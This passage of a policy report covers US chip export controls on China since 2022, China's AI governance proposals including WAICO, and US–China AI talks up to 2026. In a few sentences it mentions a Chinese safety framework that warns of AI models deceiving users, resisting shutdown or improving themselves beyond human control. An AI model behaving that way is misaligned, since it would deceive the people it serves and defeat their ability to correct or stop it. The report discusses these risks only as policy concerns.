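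The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justifies the rules by arguing that China uses advanced chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions.

Under these rules, companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful chips or to supply Chinese factories that could make advanced chips. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence to supply a factory owned by a Chinese company. The rules also covered some foreign-made chips that depended on American technology, which limited China's ability to buy equivalents elsewhere.

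Regulators score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Most leading AI developers use chips from Nvidia, an American company. Its H100 and H200 both score 15,832, and its newer B300 scores about 54,000.

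Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing weaker chips for China, just under the limits. The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the Bureau added a performance density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. It also extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 more Chinese entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

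### The reversals over the H20 and H200

Since January 2025, the United States has tightened and loosened the controls several times.

| Date | American action | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Caps chip sales to most countries, partly to stop China from getting chips through them | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Drops the January caps, but requires licences for chip-design software | Mixed |
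| July 2025 | Drops the software licences | Looser |
| August 2025 | Approves H20 sales for a 15 percent share of the proceeds | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the September rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of advanced chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

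The H20 was one of the chips Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. When the US government restricted it anyway, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Four months later the government approved sales of the chip in return for a share of the revenue. Some former officials objected that the government was taking money for a national security decision.

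The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and the conditions for selling it were stricter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualified only if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000. A seller could ship no more than half as many chips to China as it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the seller had to list any remote users in China and several other countries.

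By May 2026 the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese-linked companies, about a quarter of the number requested. The figures come from a congressional committee, and the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) cautions that the approvals do not mean the sales went through. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

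Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, after a scandal over a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, the Commerce Department released a rule restricting this. Exporters need a licence if they know a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the data centre will not identify its customers, the department presumes that the exporter knows. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

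The summit did not loosen the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who represents the United States in its AI talks with China, said the next day that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He saw no need to restrict older chips further.

### What China did in response

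China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. In 2014 its government set the goal of leading the world in every part of chip production by 2030. By 2025 Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments in the domestic market, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

Those chips are still weaker and in short supply. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, and that China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that works, it would show that a Chinese company can train a leading model mainly on domestic hardware.

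The Chinese government has also held back purchases of American chips. Trump said in May that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because "they want to develop their own", and in November Bessent described a "paucity of orders". Fudan University puts more of the blame on the conditions the United States attached to the sales. It argues that sending the chips through the United States for testing raised fears of tampering, and that accepting the terms would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

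China's reluctance to buy the H200 is some evidence against the inferiority explanation. A government that mainly wanted to close the gap quickly would have bought as many H200s as it could. China's leaders seem to have cared more about not depending on an American supplier. Chinese AI companies apparently had different priorities, since they kept renting Nvidia chips abroad and using smuggled ones.

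China had already raised security concerns on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it resume H20 sales. China's internet regulator summoned the company that day to explain alleged back doors, which are hidden ways to access or control a chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. The accusation also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but the security fear was more than a pretext because the proposals in Congress were real.

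China's strongest countermeasure was to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronics. China controls most of the supply. In July 2025, the United States dropped its licence requirement for exports of chip-design software to China after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. That autumn, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in exchange China would delay new rare-earth restrictions by a year, Reuters reported.

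China could soon use rare earths as a countermeasure again, because the truce on them expires on 10 January 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*). After the November rule, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

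### Why safety proposals can look like denial

A cap on the computing power used to train AI would restrict the same resource that the export controls already deny China, so Chinese officials could see it as a second attempt to hold the country back. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, found it hard to imagine China cooperating closely on AI governance while the United States restricted its hardware. "Logically, that just doesn't make sense," he said, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI*.

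American documents give this suspicion some support. Even the rule that opened sales of the H200 was meant to keep the buyer's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Bessent spent months pushing for the November restrictions while preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether Bessent's safety proposals served the same purpose as the restrictions.

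Some agreement has remained possible despite the controls. Three days after Washington released the November rule, Xi agreed with Trump that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. That commitment requires no inspections or cuts in chips. Distrust over chips seems more likely to block limits on computing power than to block promises about how to use AI.

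### What Washington could trade

The United States made no known concessions to China in the nuclear talks of 2019–2020 and 2023–2024. In AI talks, the US could offer China access to chips, chip-making machines or rented computing power. The two exchanges of 2025 showed that the US would relax some controls in return for something it wanted strongly enough, although American officials say the controls are not up for negotiation in the AI talks.

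But China won that relief by threatening rare earth supplies, and it promised nothing about AI. Beijing may conclude that it can get more by pressuring American industry than by accepting limits on its own industry.

Offering chips also helps in a negotiation only if China wants them. China has shown little interest in the H200, so offering more of them might achieve very little. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a stronger offer, but China might get those anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*, Bessent suggested in November 2025 that Washington might sell them to China once they were a few generations old, perhaps in 12 or 24 months. If China expects to get a chip by waiting, it has less reason to accept a limit to get it sooner.

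### Whether the controls encourage China to stall

China might also delay an agreement until it can make enough chips itself. It would then have less to lose if the United States cut off supplies, and it could use more of the computing power that an equal ceiling would allow. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, said the Chinese had decided that they "cannot, in their view, be dependent on the democratic world's technologies".

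Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. He had a commercial interest in selling to China, and the policy of 2014 shows that Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency. The controls probably made that goal more urgent, and the repeated reversals of 2025 and 2026 probably did too, because it is hard to plan a data centre around a supplier whose government may change the rules within months.

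Delaying AI limits until China can supply its own chips could leave it further behind, though. DeepSeek limited the use of its chatbot in November to free computing power for training, and engineers at three leading Chinese companies said shortages had slowed their research. If China really is ten years behind in making the best chips, it could keep losing ground for most of that time. That would support McGuire's argument that a wide and growing American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. However, Chinese leaders may expect to catch up much sooner, and they have said nothing in public to show that they are delaying AI limits for this reason.

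### The "chips for safety" bargain

The obvious trade would be "chips for safety". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, defines it as easing American controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger AI safety measures. China sought relief from the controls at the first US–China AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. Singer says the United States was right to reject the idea then and should reject it again.

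One objection to trading chips for safety commitments is that the US could not take back chips Nvidia had delivered, whereas China could break its commitments a year later. Safety measures are also harder to check than chip shipments, because a developer can publish a testing policy and still run the tests badly or hide a more dangerous model.

The chips would also help China close the gap that the controls are meant to preserve, and China could use them to train models for business or the military. Americans who regard Chinese progress in AI as the main danger would therefore expect supplying the chips to do more harm than China's promise could prevent.

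A third objection is that the United States may not need to offer concessions. Singer points out that China has begun to invest more in AI safety and the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. If China wants to prevent terrorists from misusing its models, it will take some precautions for its own sake. Offering concessions in return for precautions could encourage China to withhold those it would otherwise have taken.

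Supporters of a bargain could reply that Washington has already approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s without getting a safety commitment in return, and that it could have asked for one, since it had accepted the risk of selling the chips. This argument is weaker for chips more advanced than the H200, which Washington has not agreed to sell.

Renting computing power to Chinese customers would answer part of the first objection. The operator of an American data centre could see how much computing a Chinese customer used, and could cut the customer off at once if China broke its promise. The November rule closes off most rental in other countries, but its text does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review. A small trial might offer Chinese developers rented computing in American data centres in return for joint safety tests.

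China would object too. Renting would leave its companies dependent on a rival that could cut them off in the middle of a training run. Fudan University argues that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unreliable. Washington has changed its chip policy so often that Beijing could not count on it to keep its side of a longer agreement. Congress is also considering giving itself the power to block individual export licences.

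### Counting, locating and inspecting chips

Chips are the most likely means of checking compliance with a limit on AI because, as Daley points out, a large training run needs thousands of them in one place. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so they are also easier to trace than model files, which are simple to copy and hide.

A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Epoch AI's speculative figure for training GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100's TPP corresponds to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips run at 40 percent of that speed in practice, the number needed is

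N = 6.6 × 10²⁵ / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × T)

where T is the length of the training run in seconds. A 90-day run would take about 21,000 H100s. A group of 758, the limit in the November rule, would need about seven years. That rule therefore restricts far more than the training of the largest models.

Inspectors would have to count the chips accurately. If China declared a million chips of this kind, a count that missed 2 percent would miss almost enough to train another GPT-5. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, since a country could move them between sites to confuse the count. And they might have to check how the chips were being used, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one.

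The export controls already include versions of these checks. Sellers report how many chips they have shipped, laboratories test the chips, and American officials visit foreign buyers to confirm who is using the goods. These visits need the host government's cooperation. In 2022 the Bureau announced that if a government obstructed a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on a warning list, and after another 60 days it could begin blacklisting the buyer.

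China's experience of chip inspection has therefore been one-sided. American officials check Chinese companies, and those that fail lose supplies. An AI agreement would have to make inspection mutual and separate it from enforcement of the export controls, or Chinese officials would have reason to think the inspections were helping to enforce those controls.

China would still lose more from openness than the United States would. A full inventory would show which chips had arrived illegally and might help American investigators trace the suppliers. It would also reveal how many usable chips Huawei's factories produce, which would help Washington decide which machines or materials to restrict next. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor, doubted before the Shenzhen summit that China would want a discussion that "jeopardizes any supply networks it has built". The United States would also expose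 commercial and military secrets, but China could not use them to cut off the American supply of advanced chips.

Devices that report a chip's location raise the same problem. If Nvidia designed the device, Chinese officials would have to trust an American company not to include anything else in it, and their summons of Nvidia in July 2025 shows how little they trust the company. American officials would have the same worry about a device designed in China.

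Disclosing its computing capacity may disadvantage China less than it appears, because outsiders already know a good deal about it. Epoch AI has estimated that a large Huawei-equipped data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. China would give up less by confirming what satellite images already show than by opening its factories. A first agreement could cover only the largest data centres, and the United States could promise not to use the declarations to enforce export controls, though Beijing might not believe that promise.

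Verifying limits by counting chips may also get harder over time. American export records can help count Nvidia's chips, but they do not cover Huawei's. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

### The Soviet cut-off as a precedent

The United States never supplied China's nuclear weapons programme, so it had no supplies to withhold or offer in return for restraint. The nearest precedent for the chip controls came from the Soviet Union, which began withdrawing its nuclear help to China in 1959.

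Cutting off Soviet help did not persuade China to accept the test ban. By 1963 China had learned to manage without that help, so Moscow had little left to withdraw. The United States could lose its influence over Chinese AI in the same way if it denied China every useful chip and Huawei filled the gap.

But AI chips are much harder to replace than the Soviet help was. China needed only a modest number of bombs to deter an attack, and a working design stayed useful for years. AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips, and the best ones improve with every generation. China could make its own chips and still remain far behind, which would give it a reason to bargain that it did not have in 1963.

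### The case questions

| Question | Export controls since 2022 | A "chips for safety" bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Where did China stand? | Close behind in models, far behind in chips | The same |
| What would the limit have fixed in place? | The American lead in computing power | Depends on the terms; the chips themselves would narrow the gap |
| Who wrote it? | The United States alone | No agreed draft exists |
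| How would the parties have checked it? | Licences, laboratory tests and visits to buyers, all under American rules | Chip counts and tests of models are the likeliest means |
| What did the other side offer China? | Some relief in return for rare earths, none for limits on AI | Advanced chips |
| What did China do? | Built its own chips, bought few H200s and restricted rare earths | Sought relief from the controls in 2024; the United States refused |

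The exchanges over rare earths show that China will bargain over chip controls when both sides have something to withhold. Washington has never offered China more chips in return for limits on its AI, so it is unclear whether China would accept such a deal. China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that any such offer would have to include a supply of chips that Beijing believed the next American government could not easily cut off.

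## China's proposals for global AI governance since 2023

Since 2023 China has put forward its own proposals for governing AI. None would cap how capable a country's AI may become or how much computing power it may use. China mostly offers help to developing countries and objects to restrictions on technology. It also talks a good deal about safety but has attached few obligations to these statements.

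### What the texts oblige anyone to do

| Text | What it mainly asks for | Duties for China |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Human control of AI, equal rights to develop it, no technology barriers | None that bind |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperation on the risks of advanced AI | None that bind |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Help for developing countries | None that bind |
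| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Shared data, computing power, open source and standards | None that bind |
| Agreement on a world AI organisation, July 2026 | Cooperation among members, run from Shanghai | Host the organisation and take part in it |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | A global framework that countries agree by consensus | Deliver the aid he promised |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme. China sent it to the UN Secretary-General within a week (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) introduces nearly every request with "we should". It calls on countries to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their risk and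 stop terrorists from misusing them, but sets no deadlines, thresholds or checks for doing so.

The Initiative is more specific about what China opposes, including "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. The American chip controls fit that description. If every country followed the Initiative, the United States would have to lift the controls, while China would have to change much less.

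Two weeks later, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are international and "best addressed through international cooperation", but they did not commit to any specific restraint. This is the only text in the table that China did not initiate. China distrusts Western proposals, but it will evidently sign one that requires little of it.

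In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The resolution is a recommendation, and the United States did not vote against it. At a meeting it held with Zambia in New York that September, China announced a plan to carry out the resolution, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2024).

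Premier Li Qiang presented China's next proposal, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. Only the tenth of its 13 points is mainly about safety. It recommends risk assessments, better testing and sharing information about AI threats. Most of the other points concern data, computing power, energy, standards and the use of AI in industry. The twelfth point, on aid, contains the most useful idea for a future agreement, which is to create "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". To accept each other's safety tests, countries would first have to agree on how to test a model, and any limit on capability would also require that agreement. China did not say how such a platform would work.

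### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed an international body in July 2025, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). This is the only one of these proposals to have produced a treaty, a founding agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, describes more practical work in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions limits, inspections or penalties.

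The 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. None belongs to the European Union or to the G7 group of rich democracies, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, the state broadcaster CCTV reported.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk says it takes effect on 26 November, though this may be only the date of the Russian decree. At the members' first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and criticised restrictions on technology, according to Tehran Times'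 *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

In 2023 China supported talks at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. WAICO, which has its headquarters in China, is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who studies AI governance, rejects the idea that WAICO will replace the UN. In a People's Daily interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said that the UN has legitimacy and that the new body can turn ideas into action. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

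### Xi's speech and the missing limits

Xi himself made the most concrete promises the day after the signing. He pledged 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). Outsiders could check whether China keeps these promises, but all of them are aid. A government action plan released the same day was also about development, with measures on data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

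Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control". He also said that China wanted AI to develop "with both speed and stability". He did not specify a capability level at which development should stop or a test that models should have to pass.

Weapons are the area where China has come closest to proposing an actual limit on AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for preventing lethal weapons that work without human intervention, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. How much this would restrict depends on how those weapons are defined. In a 2022 paper, China defined unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a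 ban using that definition would restrict them little.

"Human control" could become a demanding rule if governments defined it. A definition might require developers to be able to shut down any model, or forbid AI from designing its successor without human approval. Without a definition, any government can say it already complies.

China's proposals also call for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and for developers to share AI on open-source terms, but they do not say which aim should take priority when the two conflict. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. That did not matter much when open models were weak, but it matters more now that GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic, can build complete cyberattacks. A serious rule against spreading dangerous models would heavily affect Chinese companies, because they release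 most of the strongest open-weight models.

### Chinese calls for restraint

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked all developers to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In effect, the letter proposed the same temporary limit for everyone, at a level that American developers had reached and Chinese developers were still well below.

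In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep an AI far more intelligent than humans from causing a catastrophe. Xue told the same panel that existing agreements on AI were too fragmented to be effective. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

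Xue came closer to discussing a pause in the People's Daily interview in July. He said more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly. He described the danger of AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided". People's Daily is the Communist Party's main newspaper, so the party evidently tolerates public discussion of a pause.

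Xue and Zeng do not speak for the government, but both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China founded in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

Officials have used similar language without proposing to slow down. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries. In May 2026 Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. All three want there to be a way to slow or stop AI, but none of them said when China would use it.

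### The refusal of September 2026

In September 2026 China had to respond to an actual proposal to slow AI development, although it came from a company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which he said would require China's cooperation. In the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

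The Foreign Ministry replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Amodei had combined two requests, a slowdown and the containment of China, and the ministry was responding mainly to the second. Its reply therefore does not prove that China rejects any slowdown. On Amodei's terms, developers in both countries would have slowed down while the Americans were ahead and the Chinese remained short of chips. That is close to a freeze, with an extra restriction on the country that is behind. A country only slightly behind would have reason to refuse those terms even if it worried about AI as much as Amodei does.

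China also did not have to say whether it would accept better terms. On the same day, Trump dismissed calls for his government to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Because Washington opposed a slowdown, Beijing could reject the essay without being blamed for preventing one.

In May, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, had set out the terms she thought would be better. She argued that obligations should be mutual, and that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. The two sides should deal only with high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and other countries should have a say. Her views are not official policy, but they are more specific than anything in the government's texts. Under her terms, China's acceptance of a slowdown would depend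 as much on who wrote the rules as on how strict they were.

### The comparison with nuclear abolition

China's AI proposals resemble its calls in 1963 and 1964 for all countries to give up nuclear weapons. In both cases China addressed the whole world instead of bargaining with the United States, objected to a few countries holding a monopoly, and gave up little itself. China now prefers to work through the UN, but in 1963 it proposed a separate world conference because the government in Taiwan still held China's UN seat.

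China's AI proposals would require it to give up little even if every country accepted them, whereas its nuclear proposals carried little risk only because the other powers were sure to refuse. Other governments can therefore accept the AI proposals, and many have, so China has been able to carry some of them out. Its success in doing so is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on AI.

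China's position has also changed since 1963, when it had no nuclear weapons to give up. Chinese companies now make some of the world's strongest AI models, so any serious rule on testing or releasing models would bind them as soon as it took effect.

China already regulates AI companies at home. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public are responsible for the content their models produce. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

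These rules matter for an international agreement because they show that the government can hold back a product that its own companies want to sell. Their main purpose, though, is to protect the party's control over information. They do not apply to models that a company keeps from the public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model for its own use without breaking them. They also give foreign governments no way to check what Chinese developers are doing. The closest nuclear parallel is China's no-first-use pledge, which it also adopted alone and enforces itself.

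### Why China makes these proposals

One explanation is that Chinese leaders really are worried. The best evidence comes from documents written for use in China, since a government has less reason to exaggerate its concerns to its own engineers. In September 2026 the national committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards published a new version of its safety framework. According to MIRI, the committee warned that AI's ability to improve itself might exceed human control, and it discussed models that deceive their users or resist being shut down. The framework is guidance, not law, but developers in China are among its main readers.

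MIRI's collection makes the case for China's sincerity look somewhat stronger than it is. It quotes Xi on keeping AI "always under human control" but leaves out his next sentence, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Xi treated the two as parts of one position. China wants protection both from dangerous AI and from restrictions that Washington justifies on security grounds. Its worry about dangerous AI could be sincere without being strong enough to make it accept a limit.

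Others think that China mainly wants influence in developing countries. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the Shanghai conference who read Xi's speech as a signal that China could be a reliable partner to them. Help for developing countries takes up more space in the texts than safety does, which supports this view. The Business Times argues that WAICO could also influence how its members use AI without having any formal power over them. If members adopt technical standards that suit Chinese systems, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. Xue spoke openly about the benefit to Chinese companies, which he expects to build infrastructure abroad and learn from the new uses that other countries find for AI.

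China's help can still be useful to other countries even if China offers it to gain influence. In Xue's interview, the journalist mentioned an Ethiopian delegate who valued Chinese AI because it supports Amharic, a language that she thought developers had long overlooked. Countries with few chips and no leading AI companies have good reason to join a body that offers them training and access.

A less generous reading is that China makes its proposals to embarrass Washington. The Action Plan came out a few days after the White House published its own AI plan, as ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) points out. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that Xie invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and that some see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep AI and chip supply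 chains secure from China. China gave up nothing by inviting the United States, and a refusal would make the United States look unwilling to cooperate.

The timing is weak evidence, since Shanghai usually holds its AI conference in July regardless of what the White House does. China's complaints about technology barriers also serve a purpose beyond embarrassing the United States. China has a large material interest in ending the chip controls, so it would probably make those complaints even if no other country were listening.

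The wish for influence explains more of the texts' content than the other two motives do, but real concern best explains why the safety language also appears in China's domestic guidance. WAICO may provide a better test of China's motives, because China has more influence there than in any other international body and American pressure can't explain what it proposes. China could propose that members test powerful open-weight models before release, under a standard that also applied to Chinese developers. Proposing and following such a rule would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech. If WAICO spends its first years on training courses and technical standards, that will strengthen the case that it exists mainly to give China influence.

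### The case questions

| Question | Initiative and Action Plan, 2023–2025 | WAICO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did China stand? | Behind in models but catching up; far behind in chips | Close behind in models, far behind in chips |
| What would the limit have fixed in place? | Nothing; lifting chip controls would help China catch up | Nothing; it caps no capability |
| Who wrote it? | China | China led; 38 countries signed |
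| How would the parties have checked it? | No checks; China only suggested shared safety testing | No known checks |
| What did the other side offer China? | Nothing | Nothing; the United States has not joined |
| What did China do? | Published both and promoted them at the UN | Founded it, hosts it and ratified first |

China readily supports commitments that set no limits and require no inspections. All three explanations of its nuclear refusals predict this, so the proposals don't help determine which is right. Only a proposal that would require China to give something up could do that, and China has not made one on AI so far.

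## US–China AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen, 2024–2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, US and Chinese officials held talks on AI twice, and their presidents discussed it at five summits. The two governments agreed on a rule about nuclear weapons, a direct line for emergencies and a continuing dialogue. The American side says they also agreed on a broader rule about military AI. Neither government appears to have proposed a cap on AI capabilities.

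### Geneva, May 2024

The first formal session took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, as MacCarthy and Schonander report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They blame this mismatch for turning the discussion from AI risks to politics and trade. Singer adds that China used the meeting to seek relief from the chip controls.

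Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua University researcher who doubted that China could cooperate closely while the United States restricted its access to hardware, is more positive about the meeting. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he calls it a "cautious but meaningful step" that made AI a standing item between the governments, and he doesn't mention a quarrel over trade. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting was about military uses of AI, while Sun says it covered AI's risks and global governance.

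The two governments did not hold formal talks on AI risks again for more than two years, so Sun was too optimistic about the subject becoming a standing item on their agenda.

China's choice of delegates could mean it saw the meeting mainly as a chance to bargain over chips, as the linkage explanation predicts. But China may have had few technical officials to send, because it didn't found its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes until February 2025.

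### Seoul and Lima

In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding text on responsible use. China attended but declined to endorse it.

Inferiority and secrecy don't explain this refusal well, because the text set no limits on capabilities and required no inspections. Distrust of a text that the United States and its allies supported explains it better, but not fully, because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, another non-binding text from an American ally, less than a year before. That declaration covered the risks of advanced AI in general, so China may have objected this time to discussing its armed forces in such a forum.

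At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had suspended nuclear talks with the United States in July because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the dispute did not prevent Xi from agreeing to this one-sentence statement.

The statement required little of either country. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already preferred. Sun rates the statement more highly, writing that it drew a clear red line for military AI.

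The clarity of the line depends on what counts as human control. Suppose an AI warning system reports 20 incoming missiles, a second AI system recommends a counterattack, and a president has six minutes to decide. If the president approves, a human has made the decision, as the statement requires, but everything the president knew about the attack came from machines.

Sun suggests addressing this by dividing nuclear operations into steps and identifying the risks of using AI at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. His approach would make the rule much stronger, but each side would have to explain how its command system works, and Sun expects little openness about nuclear weapons in the near term. He also suggests encouraging Britain, France and Russia to adopt the existing principle.

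### Busan and Beijing

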